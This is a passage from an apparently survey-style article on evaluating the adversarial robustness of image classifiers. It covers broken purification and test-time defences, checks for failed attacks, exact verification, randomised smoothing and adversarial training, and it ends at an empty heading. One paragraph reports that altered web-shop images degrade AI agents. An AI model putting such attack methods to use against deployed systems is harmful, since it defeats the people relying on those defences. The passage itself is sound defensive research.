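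*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) examined how well these defences withstand an attacker who also knows the random draws. It concluded that their robustness comes mostly from randomness and that they remove little of the perturbation. It proposed training the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations as well as ordinary noise. *ADBM* (2024) attacked DiffPure with exact gradients and many random draws, found earlier tests insufficient, and also proposed a new purifier.

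Recent papers have improved their tests unevenly. *NADD* (2026) warns that the adjoint method can overstate robustness, and tests its own purifier on 512 images using PGD with 20 random draws per step. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* adjusts the amount of noise for each image and includes that adjustment in its attacks, but still takes gradients from a surrogate process.

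*TARO* (2026) responds directly to the smoothed attack by Kassis and colleagues. It confirms that two standard purifiers fall to 0.0% on CIFAR-10 and claims that its own method stays substantially more robust. The method also withstood examples made for another purifier, but this was only a transfer attack.

Computational demands still limit what defenders test. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) applies the idea to sound. It uses EOT and approximates the purifier's gradient with the identity because exact gradients were too demanding. It also leaves one rival defence out of the adaptive test because that defence needs three diffusion passes per run. The identity approximation did badly against DiffPure, so this test probably gives only a loose upper bound on the defence's robustness.

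Simpler cleaning methods have the same weakness in newer settings. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) studies AI agents that view web-shop pages that the shop's owner may have visibly altered. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know about the defence and 8.3% against one who did. With Gaussian noise, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. These figures are rough because the test used only 60 pages, but the drops are well outside the margins of error.

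Kassis and colleagues suggest that future purifiers could use random processes that attackers can't see. Such a defence would have to pass the same tests as any other defence that relies on a secret.

### Defences that optimise for every input

Some defences do extra computation on each input at classification time. Purification changes the input, while other defences adjust the model's weights or internal values for each image. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested nine defences of both kinds on CIFAR-10 in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. The table names each defence by its first designer. Running time is relative to the underlying model, and the last column gives that model's accuracy under attack without the added defence. The attack budget is 8/255, except for Chen, where it is 2/255.

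| Defence | Running time | Claimed | Re-evaluated | Underlying model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Chen | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Wu | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Alfarra | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Shi | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Qian | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Hwang | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Mao | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
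| Yoon | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Four of the nine defences made the underlying model slightly less robust, and Alfarra's made no difference. Only Yoon's purifier gave a large gain, raising robust accuracy from 0% to 33.7%, but adversarial training achieves more without the extra running time. The high robustness claimed for Wu's, Alfarra's and Mao's defences came largely from the robust models they were built on.

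Kang and colleagues tested their defence by running AutoAttack on the underlying model and passing the results to the defended one. This was a mistake because, by default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails or when the model already gets that image wrong. The underlying model was robust, so most of the supposed adversarial examples were unaltered images, and accuracy appeared to rise from 53.9% to 60.9%. When Croce and colleagues instead transferred the highest-loss image for every input, whether or not it had fooled the underlying model, accuracy fell to 52.2%.

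These running times also slow down evaluation. If the underlying model takes 10 milliseconds per image, Mao's defence takes about 4 seconds. An attack with 100 steps and 20 draws per step runs the defence 2,000 times, which takes more than two hours for one image, not counting the gradient calculations. An evaluator with limited computing time has to use fewer steps or draws, which loosens the upper limit on robust accuracy, or fewer images, which widens the margin of error.

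## How can an evaluator tell a robust model from a failed attack?

An image may survive an attack because the model is robust on that image or because the search missed an adversarial example, and the survival rate alone can't separate the two cases. An evaluator can look for results that would be impossible if the attack had missed nothing, or try the attack on a model that is certain to have adversarial examples.

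### Results that should be impossible

Carlini and colleagues listed many such checks in 2019. Most of them rely on the fact that giving an attacker more options can't make the best possible attack weaker, because the attacker can ignore the extra options.

An evaluator can first compare results across perturbation budgets, since robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows. Suppose an attack leaves 60% accuracy at 4/255 and 65% at 8/255. True robust accuracy at 8/255 is at most 60%, so the attack at 8/255 missed adversarial examples for at least 5% of the images. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports this kind of irregularity for Auto-PGD at increasing budgets on one of its voting networks.

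If an attacker may change an image enough, accuracy must fall to the level of guessing. On MNIST, the median L2 distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9, so no defence can force an attacker to change a typical image by more than that. With no limit, the attacker could replace the image with one from another class, so an unlimited attack that fails on even one image is not working properly.

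More steps shouldn't weaken an attack, provided it keeps the best point it has found. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking whether the success rate rises. If it does, the original number was too low. White-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but they cite a case that needed a million. An attack with many steps should also succeed more often than a single-step attack.

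A white-box attacker can ignore the gradients and run any black-box attack, so if a black-box attack does better than a gradient attack, the gradient attack is weaker than it should be. RobustBench automatically flags a model when Square, a random-search attack, lowers its accuracy more than the gradient attacks in AutoAttack do. A version of this check that takes less computation tries a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images. These comparisons are less useful for defences that make random choices, because current gradient-free attacks do badly against them.

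*Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defences that clean images by compressing them, illustrates the white-box check. With the Hyperprior compression model as the defence, accuracy was 78.84% under white-box PGD but 48.76% under black-box PGD. BPDA with a neural network as the smooth substitute reduced it to 0.98%.

Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks image by image, because averages can hide a failed attack. Suppose a gradient attack fools the model on 60% of images and a black-box attack on 40%. The gradient attack does better, as expected, but if there are 15% of images on which only the black-box attack works, the gradient attack has missed adversarial examples for at least that share.

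When a check fails, the evaluator can look for the cause by simplifying the defence. Carlini and colleagues suggest holding the random choices constant, or removing every component that is supposed to provide robustness. If the attack still fails on what remains, something else is interfering with it.

### Ensemble Diversity

The Ensemble Diversity defence, by Tianyu Pang and other colleagues, averages the predictions of several networks and trains them to disagree about the less likely classes. The training loss is

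(sum of the networks' cross-entropy losses) − αH − βV².

H is the entropy of the combined prediction, which is higher when the probability is spread over more classes. V is the volume spanned by the networks' lists of probabilities after removing the leading class, and it grows as those lists point in more different directions. The weights α and β set how much each term counts. The idea was that networks that differ in this way would be harder to fool.

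Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in this training loss that should mask gradients, but some of the published results looked odd. At a budget of 0.02, the defence had 30.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 27.8% for a leading adversarially trained model. PGD also did worse than the basic iterative method, which is the same attack without the random starting point. The defence's paper used many attacks, but several were so similar that if one failed, the others probably would too.

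They suspected that the attacks had stopped too early. The original evaluation took ten steps of ε/10, so the search could move each colour value by at most ε from its starting point. If ε is 10 levels and the random start moves a value 6 levels below its original level, the search can only raise it to +4, although the budget allows +10. A search that starts from the original image can reach +10. This may be why the random start made the attack weaker.

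The table shows what happened as Tramèr and colleagues changed the attack at a budget of 0.01.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48% |
| PGD with steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, repeated three times per image | 7% |
| Adding a different attack | 5% |
| Repeating that attack on the remaining images | 0% |

Taking more than 250 steps made no difference, so an evaluator who relied on the doubling check would have concluded that 10% of the images were robust, when in fact none were. The check can show that a search has converged, but a converged search can still miss adversarial examples.

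*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) introduced the additional attack. It starts from a misclassified image far from the original and follows the decision boundary inwards, whereas PGD starts near the original and moves outwards. Tramèr and colleagues made the starting images with PGD at a budget of 0.15, and 20 steps of the new attack then reduced accuracy to 5%.

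### Planting adversarial examples

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test the attack on a model with adversarial examples built into it. For each test image x, they do the following:

1. Draw many random points well inside the budget around x, and one or more points at exactly distance ε.
2. Run all of these through the defended network up to its last layer.
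3. Train a new last layer that puts x and the inner points in one class and the outer points in another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its logits have the same range as the original model's.
5. Run the original attack on this two-class model, starting from x.

Every outer point is an adversarial example for the new model, so a perfect attack would always succeed. The test score is the share of images on which the attack finds an adversarial example, and the pass mark is 0.95. The new model keeps most of the original network's layers, so anything in them that hinders the attack on the original model should also hinder it on the new one.

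The test could be so easy that any attack would pass. To check for this, Zimmermann and colleagues also try about as many random points as the attack makes queries to the model. They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and easing it until the attack nearly always succeeds. If random search then does almost as well, the attack's success doesn't count as a pass. The evaluator can make the test harder by using more inner points or moving the decision boundary closer to the planted examples.

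The test ranked three attacks sensibly on a defence by Mustafa and colleagues. The original PGD attack reduced the model's accuracy to 32.32%, Auto-PGD reduced it to 8.16%, and a third attack reduced it to 0.71%. As the test became harder, the first two attacks scored lower on it, while the third and strongest attack kept a perfect score.

Detectors need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the detector must accept the planted examples. In the inverted version, it must reject them, and the attacker must find an input it rejects. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both. The original attack on a detector by Yang and colleagues scored 0.26 and 0.63. A new attack that used feature matching scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

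Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven evaluations failed. Stronger attacks had already broken nine of those eleven defences. The other two were Yang and colleagues' detector and a defence by Sarkar and colleagues. The attack used to evaluate the Sarkar defence found a planted example only 4% of the time, and the evaluation code had let part of the network keep adjusting itself during the attack. Correcting this and increasing the attack steps from 20 to 75 gave a perfect test score and lowered robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

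Two flawed evaluations passed the test. The original evaluation of EMPIR attacked the class the model predicted rather than the correct class, so when the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected its mistake. The test can't reveal this error because its two-class model is always right about the original image. For the other defence, the test was too easy, with random search succeeding more than 75% of the time.

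An attack that fails the test can still be useful. Four of the improved attacks also failed, even though they had broken the defences they targeted. Their successes are still valid, but a better attack might find more. The test caught eleven of the thirteen original evaluations. Since all thirteen were flawed, this result measures how often the test catches a bad evaluation, not how often it would fail a good one.

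### Signs of trouble during the search

Evaluators can also monitor the search itself. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, define six warning signs that a program can check for. They repeated the original evaluations of seven defences, six of them already known to be flawed, and each evaluation triggered at least one warning sign.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Evaluations flagged, out of 7 |
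|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the program can't compute it | 2 |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at points very close to the image | 2 |
| Silent success | The search passes through an adversarial example but returns a later point that isn't one | 2 |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | 5 |
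| Transfer failure | The example fools a stand-in model but not the defended one | 1 |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | 5 |

Each indicator suggests a fix, such as BPDA when the gradient is unavailable or EOT when the loss is unstable. Silent success is a programming error, and Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of the four most popular attack libraries. Incomplete optimisation usually means too few steps. For Ensemble Diversity, increasing the number of steps from 10 to 100 reduced accuracy from 48% to 0%. (This test used a budget of 0.031, about three times the one Tramèr and colleagues used.)

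Before the fixes, the seven defences had between 32% and 95% accuracy on 100 images each. Afterwards, they had between 0% and 9%. The k-WTA defence had the highest remaining accuracy, 9%, and two indicators were still active for it. These correctly indicated that the attack could be improved, since Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the defence's accuracy to below 1% by averaging over ten times as many random points.

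An ordinary network and an adversarially trained one triggered no indicators, so the indicators don't flag every model. However, for each of the six other robust models that Pintor and colleagues tested, the unconstrained attack failed on between two and ten of ten images. They conclude that the robustness figures for these models are unreliable. I think the evidence is weaker than that. It proves that the search can fail somewhere, but not that it missed many adversarial examples within 8/255, the range used in the evaluation.

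### SABRE's impossible results

Carlini traced the apparent robustness of SABRE, the image-processing defence that he broke four times, to errors in its code. But several results in the published paper were already impossible or suspicious:

- At an L∞ budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image grey, it reported about 93% accuracy.
- On a collection of speech recordings, accuracy was 83.57% without an attack and 95.68% under PGD with 20 steps.
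- PGD with 100 steps left higher accuracy than an attack with one step.
- An adversarially trained MNIST network, included for comparison, had about 30% accuracy at a budget of 0.3. Earlier work had found about 90%.

IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, accepted the paper anyway. Carlini gave the 2019 checklist and images of the paper to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, and asked it to name something concerning. It correctly identified the first two problems, though he had told it which paragraph or figure to look at.

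SABRE's designers, Diallo and Patras, agreed that adversarial examples must exist at a budget of 0.5, but said an attack might not find them. This is true, but it means the 93% measures the weakness of the attack rather than the strength of the defence. They explained the speech result by saying that SABRE filters more strongly when it detects more noise. Even if this is correct, robust accuracy can't be higher than the clean accuracy of 83.57%. They attributed the low MNIST figure to training the comparison network with a weaker attack, which used 7 steps rather than 40.

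SABRE's designers disagreed with Carlini about which tests were necessary. Their paper described SABRE as almost as robust to adaptive attacks as to weak ones, but they used "adaptive" to mean choosing the most suitable existing attack for each input. They left attacks designed for SABRE to future work and considered gradient-free attacks outside their threat model. Carlini answered that anyone who can compute gradients can also discard them and use only the loss.

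### Ensemble everything everywhere

"Ensemble everything everywhere" presented more persuasive evidence of robustness. An attack on the model that started from a blank image, with no limit on the size of the change, produced pictures with recognisable features of the target class, such as a cat. The search therefore seemed to work, at least over large distances, and attacks on robust models often produce such pictures.

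Zhang and colleagues found clear signs of gradient masking when they looked at small changes to an image. They plotted the loss along two directions from the image, one of which led to an adversarial example, and the surface was full of spikes. Fixing the defence's random choices or averaging over them made the surface much smoother, though some small spikes remained. In the planted-example test, the original attack succeeded only 60% of the time.

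CrossMax, the rule that combines the scores from the network's layers, caused much of the remaining difficulty. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest score any layer gives that class and uses the third-highest result as the final score. A small change to the image can therefore change which layer determines the outcome. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a simple average during the search and restored it for the final check. The table gives the remaining accuracy on 100 images at 8/255 as they added each improvement to the attack.

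| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, as in the original evaluation | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Replacing CrossMax during the search | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging gradients over random choices | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging, the margin loss and other tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Schlarmann, Croce and Hein evaluated the defence at about the same time, using Auto-PGD. Their attack left 13.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100. Combining the two attacks lowered accuracy only slightly, to 10.9% and 13.6%. The close agreement is some evidence that a better attack wouldn't lower accuracy much further, but both attacks replaced CrossMax with an average, so they could miss the same weaknesses.

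Successful attacks need checking too, as an error in the first version of Zhang and colleagues' report shows. Their code ran several attacks in a row and measured each attack's budget from the previous attack's output instead of the original image, so after k attacks the total change could reach k × 8/255. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the mistake. The new version saves the altered images to disk, and a separate program tests them against the original images and defence.

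### What a passed check leaves open

Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect some completely ineffective defences to pass every item, and note that some of the strongest known defences, including adversarial training, fail at least one. Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software tests, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't prove that a program has none.

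Researchers sometimes wrongly treat a passed check as proof of robustness. The same feature of a defence can hinder several kinds of attack, so their success rates can be similar even when the model isn't robust. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) tested its defence with gradient, gradient-free and black-box attacks, and took their similar success rates as a sign of "genuine robustness rather than gradient masking". But this defence reduces the precision of the inputs, which can remove gradients and also hide small changes from an attack that uses only scores. The two main black-box attacks may also have used too few queries. They averaged 2,847 and 1,923, while Carlini and colleagues say that such attacks on images can need more than 100,000.

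A passed check also applies only to the network tested. According to *Auto-ART*, Li and colleagues found gradient masking in networks trained with TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, but only with certain batch sizes, learning rates and other settings. A newly trained TRADES network may therefore not give useful gradients, even if earlier ones did.

The result may also depend on the perturbation budget. In *Keep It Real*, compression models that produce more realistic images lost little accuracy under adaptive attacks, and their loss surfaces were no more jagged than those of less realistic models. *Keep It Real* presents this as evidence that realism makes the defence more robust. But at a budget of 16/255, BPDA sometimes did better than PGD with the true gradients, so white-box PGD was missing some adversarial examples.

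Outside image classification, evaluators may also need to check how they measure an attack's success. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) re-examines defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training images. Researchers had tested defences that altered the gradients using fixed attacks with fixed settings, and simple adaptive changes to these attacks recovered substantially more private information. Researchers had also judged the reconstructed images using the features of a single network, Inception. The paper recommends using more than one network, since a reconstruction that scores poorly on one network's features may still reveal the original image.

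## How close does the measured bound come to the true robustness?

An attack can pass every check above and still overstate a model's robustness by an unknown amount. Measuring that amount requires a proof. Exact methods either find an adversarial example or prove that none exists, but they are slow. Conservative methods are faster but sometimes fail to certify an image on which the model is robust.

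### Exact verification

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) turns the search for an adversarial example into a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The unknowns are the altered image's pixels and every value the network computes from them. The constraints keep each pixel within the budget, make each layer's values follow from those of the layer before, and require some wrong class to have a higher logit than the right one. Any solution is an adversarial example. If the solver proves there is no solution, the model is robust on that image.

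The difficult part is the ReLU function, y = max(v, 0), which isn't linear. If v can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, Tjeng and colleagues replace the function with four inequalities and a switch a that is either 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ v − l(1 − a).

When a = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0, which is possible only if v is 0 or less. When a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal v.

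Each switch can double the number of cases to check. But when the image can change only slightly, many units are always on or always off and need no switch. In one MNIST network with 4,804 units, an average of 121 could be either on or off, and checking an image took 3.5 seconds. A network of the same shape trained on PGD examples had 546 such units and took 136 seconds per image.

Each row of the table compares PGD with the solver on a separate network. Certified training lowers a provable upper bound on the worst loss within the budget, while adversarial training lowers the loss at points an attack has found.

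| Network | Budget (L∞) | Accuracy left by PGD | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, certified training | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% |
| MNIST, certified training | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% |
| MNIST, certified training | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% |
| MNIST, certified training | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% |
| CIFAR-10, certified training | 2/255 | 51.77% | 49.80% to 50.16% |
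| CIFAR-10, certified training | 8/255 | 23.48% | 22.40% to 22.71% |

(The CIFAR-10 rows give ranges because the solver stopped after 20 minutes on any one image.)

PGD overstated robust accuracy by about one point or less in most rows, but by almost ten points at the largest MNIST budget. It was most likely to miss an adversarial example when the nearest one was close to the edge of the budget.

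The result at 8/255 is only weak reassurance because the network classified just 27% of unaltered images correctly, which left little robustness for PGD to overstate. The network was also the largest in the study, with 107,496 units. By 2019, exact methods had not worked on networks much larger than that, and they had reached that size only on networks whose training limited what they could learn.

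### Attacks against the true minimum distance

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured how much farther an attack's adversarial example is from the original image than the closest possible one. They started from an example found by Carlini and Wagner's attack and used an exact solver, Reluplex, to look for a closer one. They then used binary search over the distance to find the true minimum to within 0.001.

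The network had fewer than 100 hidden units and classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly. Each of ten digits had the nine wrong classes as targets, which gave 90 searches per setting. The experiment covered an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of the network, with distance measured by L∞ and by L1, the sum of the absolute changes.

| Network and norm | Searches finished | Attack's average distance | True minimum | Average improvement |
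|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

(On the ordinary network with L1, only 6 searches finished, too few to use.)

Some gaps were much larger than the averages. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's distance, and for one digit, a 9, the gaps on the adversarially trained network ran from 21% to 47%. The gradient had initially led the attack away from the closest adversarial example. Random restarts helped little. Gradient descent found the known minimum after a small first step towards it, but an evaluator without the solver wouldn't know which direction to step.

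A modest error in distance can cause a small or large error in robust accuracy. Suppose an attack always finds an adversarial example 11.6% farther away than the nearest one. At a budget of 8/255, it wrongly counts an image as robust only if the nearest adversarial example is between about 7.2/255 and 8/255 away. The error in robust accuracy is the share of images in that range. This is consistent with the finding that PGD tends to miss examples near the edge of the budget.

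The finished searches on the ordinary network were also a biased sample. The attack's average distance was 0.042 on those 38 cases and 0.063 on all 90, so the solver finished mostly when an adversarial example was close. The gap on the other 52 cases could be larger or smaller.

### Randomised smoothing

Large networks need a conservative method, and one way to get a proof is to change the classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a smoothed classifier g from any base classifier f:

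g(x) = the class that f is most likely to give to x + noise.

The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. If f gives the most likely class with a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, then g gives the same answer everywhere within an L2 distance of

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ(t) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is about 0.64.

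To see why, suppose the attacker moves the image by δ, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The top class loses the most probability if f's decision boundary is a flat surface at right angles to δ. Its probability then falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

In the example, a move of 0.3 lowers the probability from 90% to about 75%, and a move of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where another class can win. Any other f with the same p loses probability at the same rate or more slowly, so it keeps its majority for any move smaller than R.

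The proof needs no information about the inside of f, so it applies to networks of any size. The cost is in estimating p:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common class as a guess.
2. Classify 100,000 more and count how often f gives that class.
3. Compute a lower limit for p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If this limit is above one half, use it to calculate R. Otherwise give no certificate.

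Classifying 100,000 copies of each image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. The number of copies also limits the radius R. Even if all 100,000 get the same class, the lower limit for p is about 0.99993 and R is about 3.8σ.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at an L2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 12% at 3. More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognise, so accuracy on clean images fell from 67% for the classifier used at 0.5 to 44% for the one used at 3.

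No method that uses only p can prove a radius larger than R, because some classifier with the same p fails just beyond R. The actual smoothed classifier g may still be robust much further out. The certificate covers g and not the existing network f, so it doesn't measure how well an attack on f has done. In practice, g has to be estimated from a sample of noisy copies of the input, and the estimate gives no answer when the vote is close. An attacker may be able to cause this within the certified radius by pushing the top class's share towards one half.

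### Adversarial training under stronger attacks

The defence whose measured robustness has held up best doesn't come with a proof. Mądry and colleagues describe adversarial training as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

minimise over weights θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

An attacker looks for the inner maximum of the loss, and the outer minimisation chooses weights that keep it low. For each batch of CIFAR-10 images, training ran PGD for 7 steps of 2 pixel levels within a budget of 8, then updated the weights using the altered images. A classical theorem justifies updating at the inner maximum, but its conditions don't strictly hold here because ReLU isn't smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. The support for the method is therefore mostly experimental.

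The table follows the CIFAR-10 model through successive attacks at 8/255. The last three rows use the public version, which has 87.14% clean accuracy.

| Attack | Run by | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% |
| One gradient step | Mądry and colleagues | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | Mądry and colleagues | 50.0% |
| PGD with the margin loss, 30 steps | Mądry and colleagues | 46.8% |
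| PGD, 20 steps | Mądry and colleagues | 45.8% |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Croce and Hein | 44.75% |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | Croce and Hein | 44.28% |
| AutoAttack | RobustBench | 44.04% |

Three years of better attacks lowered the lowest figure in the original paper by less than two percentage points. Other defences did much worse. In late 2020, RobustBench listed four from 2019 and 2020 with clean accuracy of 89% or more but robust accuracy between 0% and 1.35%.

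Nobody has an exact figure for a network this large, but small networks offer some support. Carlini and colleagues searched for the true minimum distance on a small network with and without adversarial training, and both searches finished in 35 cases. In those cases, adversarial training raised the average minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. This improvement holds against every possible attack on those images and targets. The distance found by the attack also exceeded the true minimum by a similar proportion on both versions, so adversarial training had not just made the attack worse at finding the minimum. In 7 of the 35 cases, however, the adversarially trained network was easier to fool, by an average of 12.8%.

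Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images and needs a large network. The same CIFAR-10 architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. When Mądry and colleagues trained much smaller networks against PGD, some learned only to assign every image to the same class.

### Training against a weak attack

In practice, training lowers the loss at whatever point the attack finds, and the loss there may be far below the true maximum. Training can lower that loss by making the network robust or by making the attack fail, and the objective rewards both equally.

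When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with a single gradient step at the usual budgets, the attack produced such a narrow set of altered images that the networks learned to recognise them and had no robustness to PGD. With a small enough budget, the loss is close to linear, so one step finds much the same examples as PGD and the problem largely disappears.

A designer who tests a defence with the attack used in training may therefore measure only robustness to that attack. Even the model in the table has 50.0% accuracy against its own training attack, rather than 44.04%. The overestimate was far larger for k-Winners-Take-All, whose adversarially trained version turned out to have almost no robustness. Training against a stronger attack might have produced a more robust network, so results like this are stronger evidence against the trained model than against the idea behind it.

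### The gap on CIFAR-10

The best accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 65.87% in late 2020. In the more recent standings given in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), MeanSparse, a method by Amini and colleagues that modifies networks after training, holds first place in all four rankings.

| Ranking | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
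| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The newest model in these rankings dates from 2024, so they may have stopped changing only because fewer people submit models. The scores are also upper limits on robustness, measured with a fixed set of attacks. A k-Winners-Take-All network scored 18.50% on RobustBench in late 2020, although Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced the accuracy of a network with that defence to nearly zero under attack. The leaderboard's maintainers also accept adaptive evaluations, but they consider these too slow to standardise, so they instead restrict which kinds of model can enter.

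Certified accuracy at the same norm and budget is much lower. The certified classifier cited in Tramèr's 2021 comparison of detectors and classifiers had 33% at 8/255, 42 points below MeanSparse. Later methods may have narrowed this gap. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), networks that limit how fast their outputs can change are the clear leaders at 8/255, but the paper leaves that budget out of its comparison of recent progress.

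The certified network's robust accuracy may be higher than 33%, and MeanSparse's may be lower than 75.28%. Because these are different networks, the two figures aren't the lower and upper limits for either one.

The exact results suggest that weak proofs account for much of the gap. On small MNIST networks not trained for certification, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best conservative methods certified less than half the true minimum L∞ distance. The attacks in the two studies usually came much closer to the true values. But this evidence comes from networks far smaller than those on the leaderboard, and the ten-point miss at the largest MNIST budget shows that an attack's error can grow quickly.

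### Why the norms have to match

L2 results are not a valid substitute for the missing certified figures. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), for instance, reports higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 than earlier methods at radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, which are too large to be sensible L∞ budgets.

An L2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single colour value by up to 127 levels, while an L∞ budget of 8/255 limits the change to 8 levels per value. However, the L∞ budget allows L2 distances of up to 1.74. Neither set of permitted changes contains the other, so robust accuracy under one budget does not bound robust accuracy under the other.

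An L2 certificate can be converted into an L∞ certificate, but only for a small budget. On CIFAR-10, the L2 radius of 0.64 in the smoothing example guarantees an L∞ budget of just under 3/255. Covering 8/255 would require an L2 radius of 1.74, and with σ = 0.5 the base classifier would have to give the same class to more than 99.97% of noisy copies of the input.

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) plots certified L2 accuracy against accuracy under an L∞ attack. Accuracy under attack is higher at small budgets, and the paper takes this as confirmation that certificates are pessimistic. Certificates often are pessimistic, but this comparison can't establish it, because part of the gap arises from the two norms permitting different changes to the input.

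### What neither bound covers

A model can have identical upper and lower limits on its robustness and still fail when the picture shifts sideways by one pixel. This shift usually changes many colour values by more than 8 levels, so it falls outside the budget for both the attack and the proof. The solver used by Tjeng and colleagues can handle some other changes, such as blurring, if linear inequalities can describe the permitted images, but deciding which changes to include is harder.

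Robustness in one norm may carry over to another, but that needs its own test. Mądry and colleagues attacked their L∞-trained MNIST model with L2-bounded PGD, and it kept fairly good accuracy at an L2 distance of 4.5. That accuracy probably overstates the model's robustness. A typical digit is less than 9 away from some image with a different label, so the image halfway between them is within 4.5 of both. Whatever class the model gives the halfway image, it differs from the label of at least one of the two, so PGD may well have missed many adversarial examples.

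Both limits also describe only the images tested. The 49% certified on ImageNet comes from 500 images, so it has a margin of error of about 4 points for similar photographs and does not measure robustness on other kinds of input. Bunzel likewise cautions that the leaderboard ranking may change for images that are blurred, noisy or from a new source. Smoothing can still produce a certificate for an image outside the test set, but the certificate guarantees only that g gives the same answer for nearby images, even if that answer is wrong.

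## Can the design of adaptive attacks be automated?

People designed most of the attacks in the earlier sections by reading one defence's code and working out where it was weak. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they examined. They grouped their methods under six themes, such as attacking the whole defence as one function or changing the loss to make the search easier. The most common theme applied to only seven of the defences.

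That reason rules out one fixed attack for every defence, but not a program that picks a different attack for each. Since the team used only known tools, a program that searched through them might do well.

Some parts of the work are also much easier to automate than others. A program can tune the size and number of steps, or choose a loss and a smooth substitute from those in the literature. It is harder to automate noticing that a defence checks only the detector for the predicted class, and writing a loss to suit, because this requires understanding the defence.

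### Four fixed attacks

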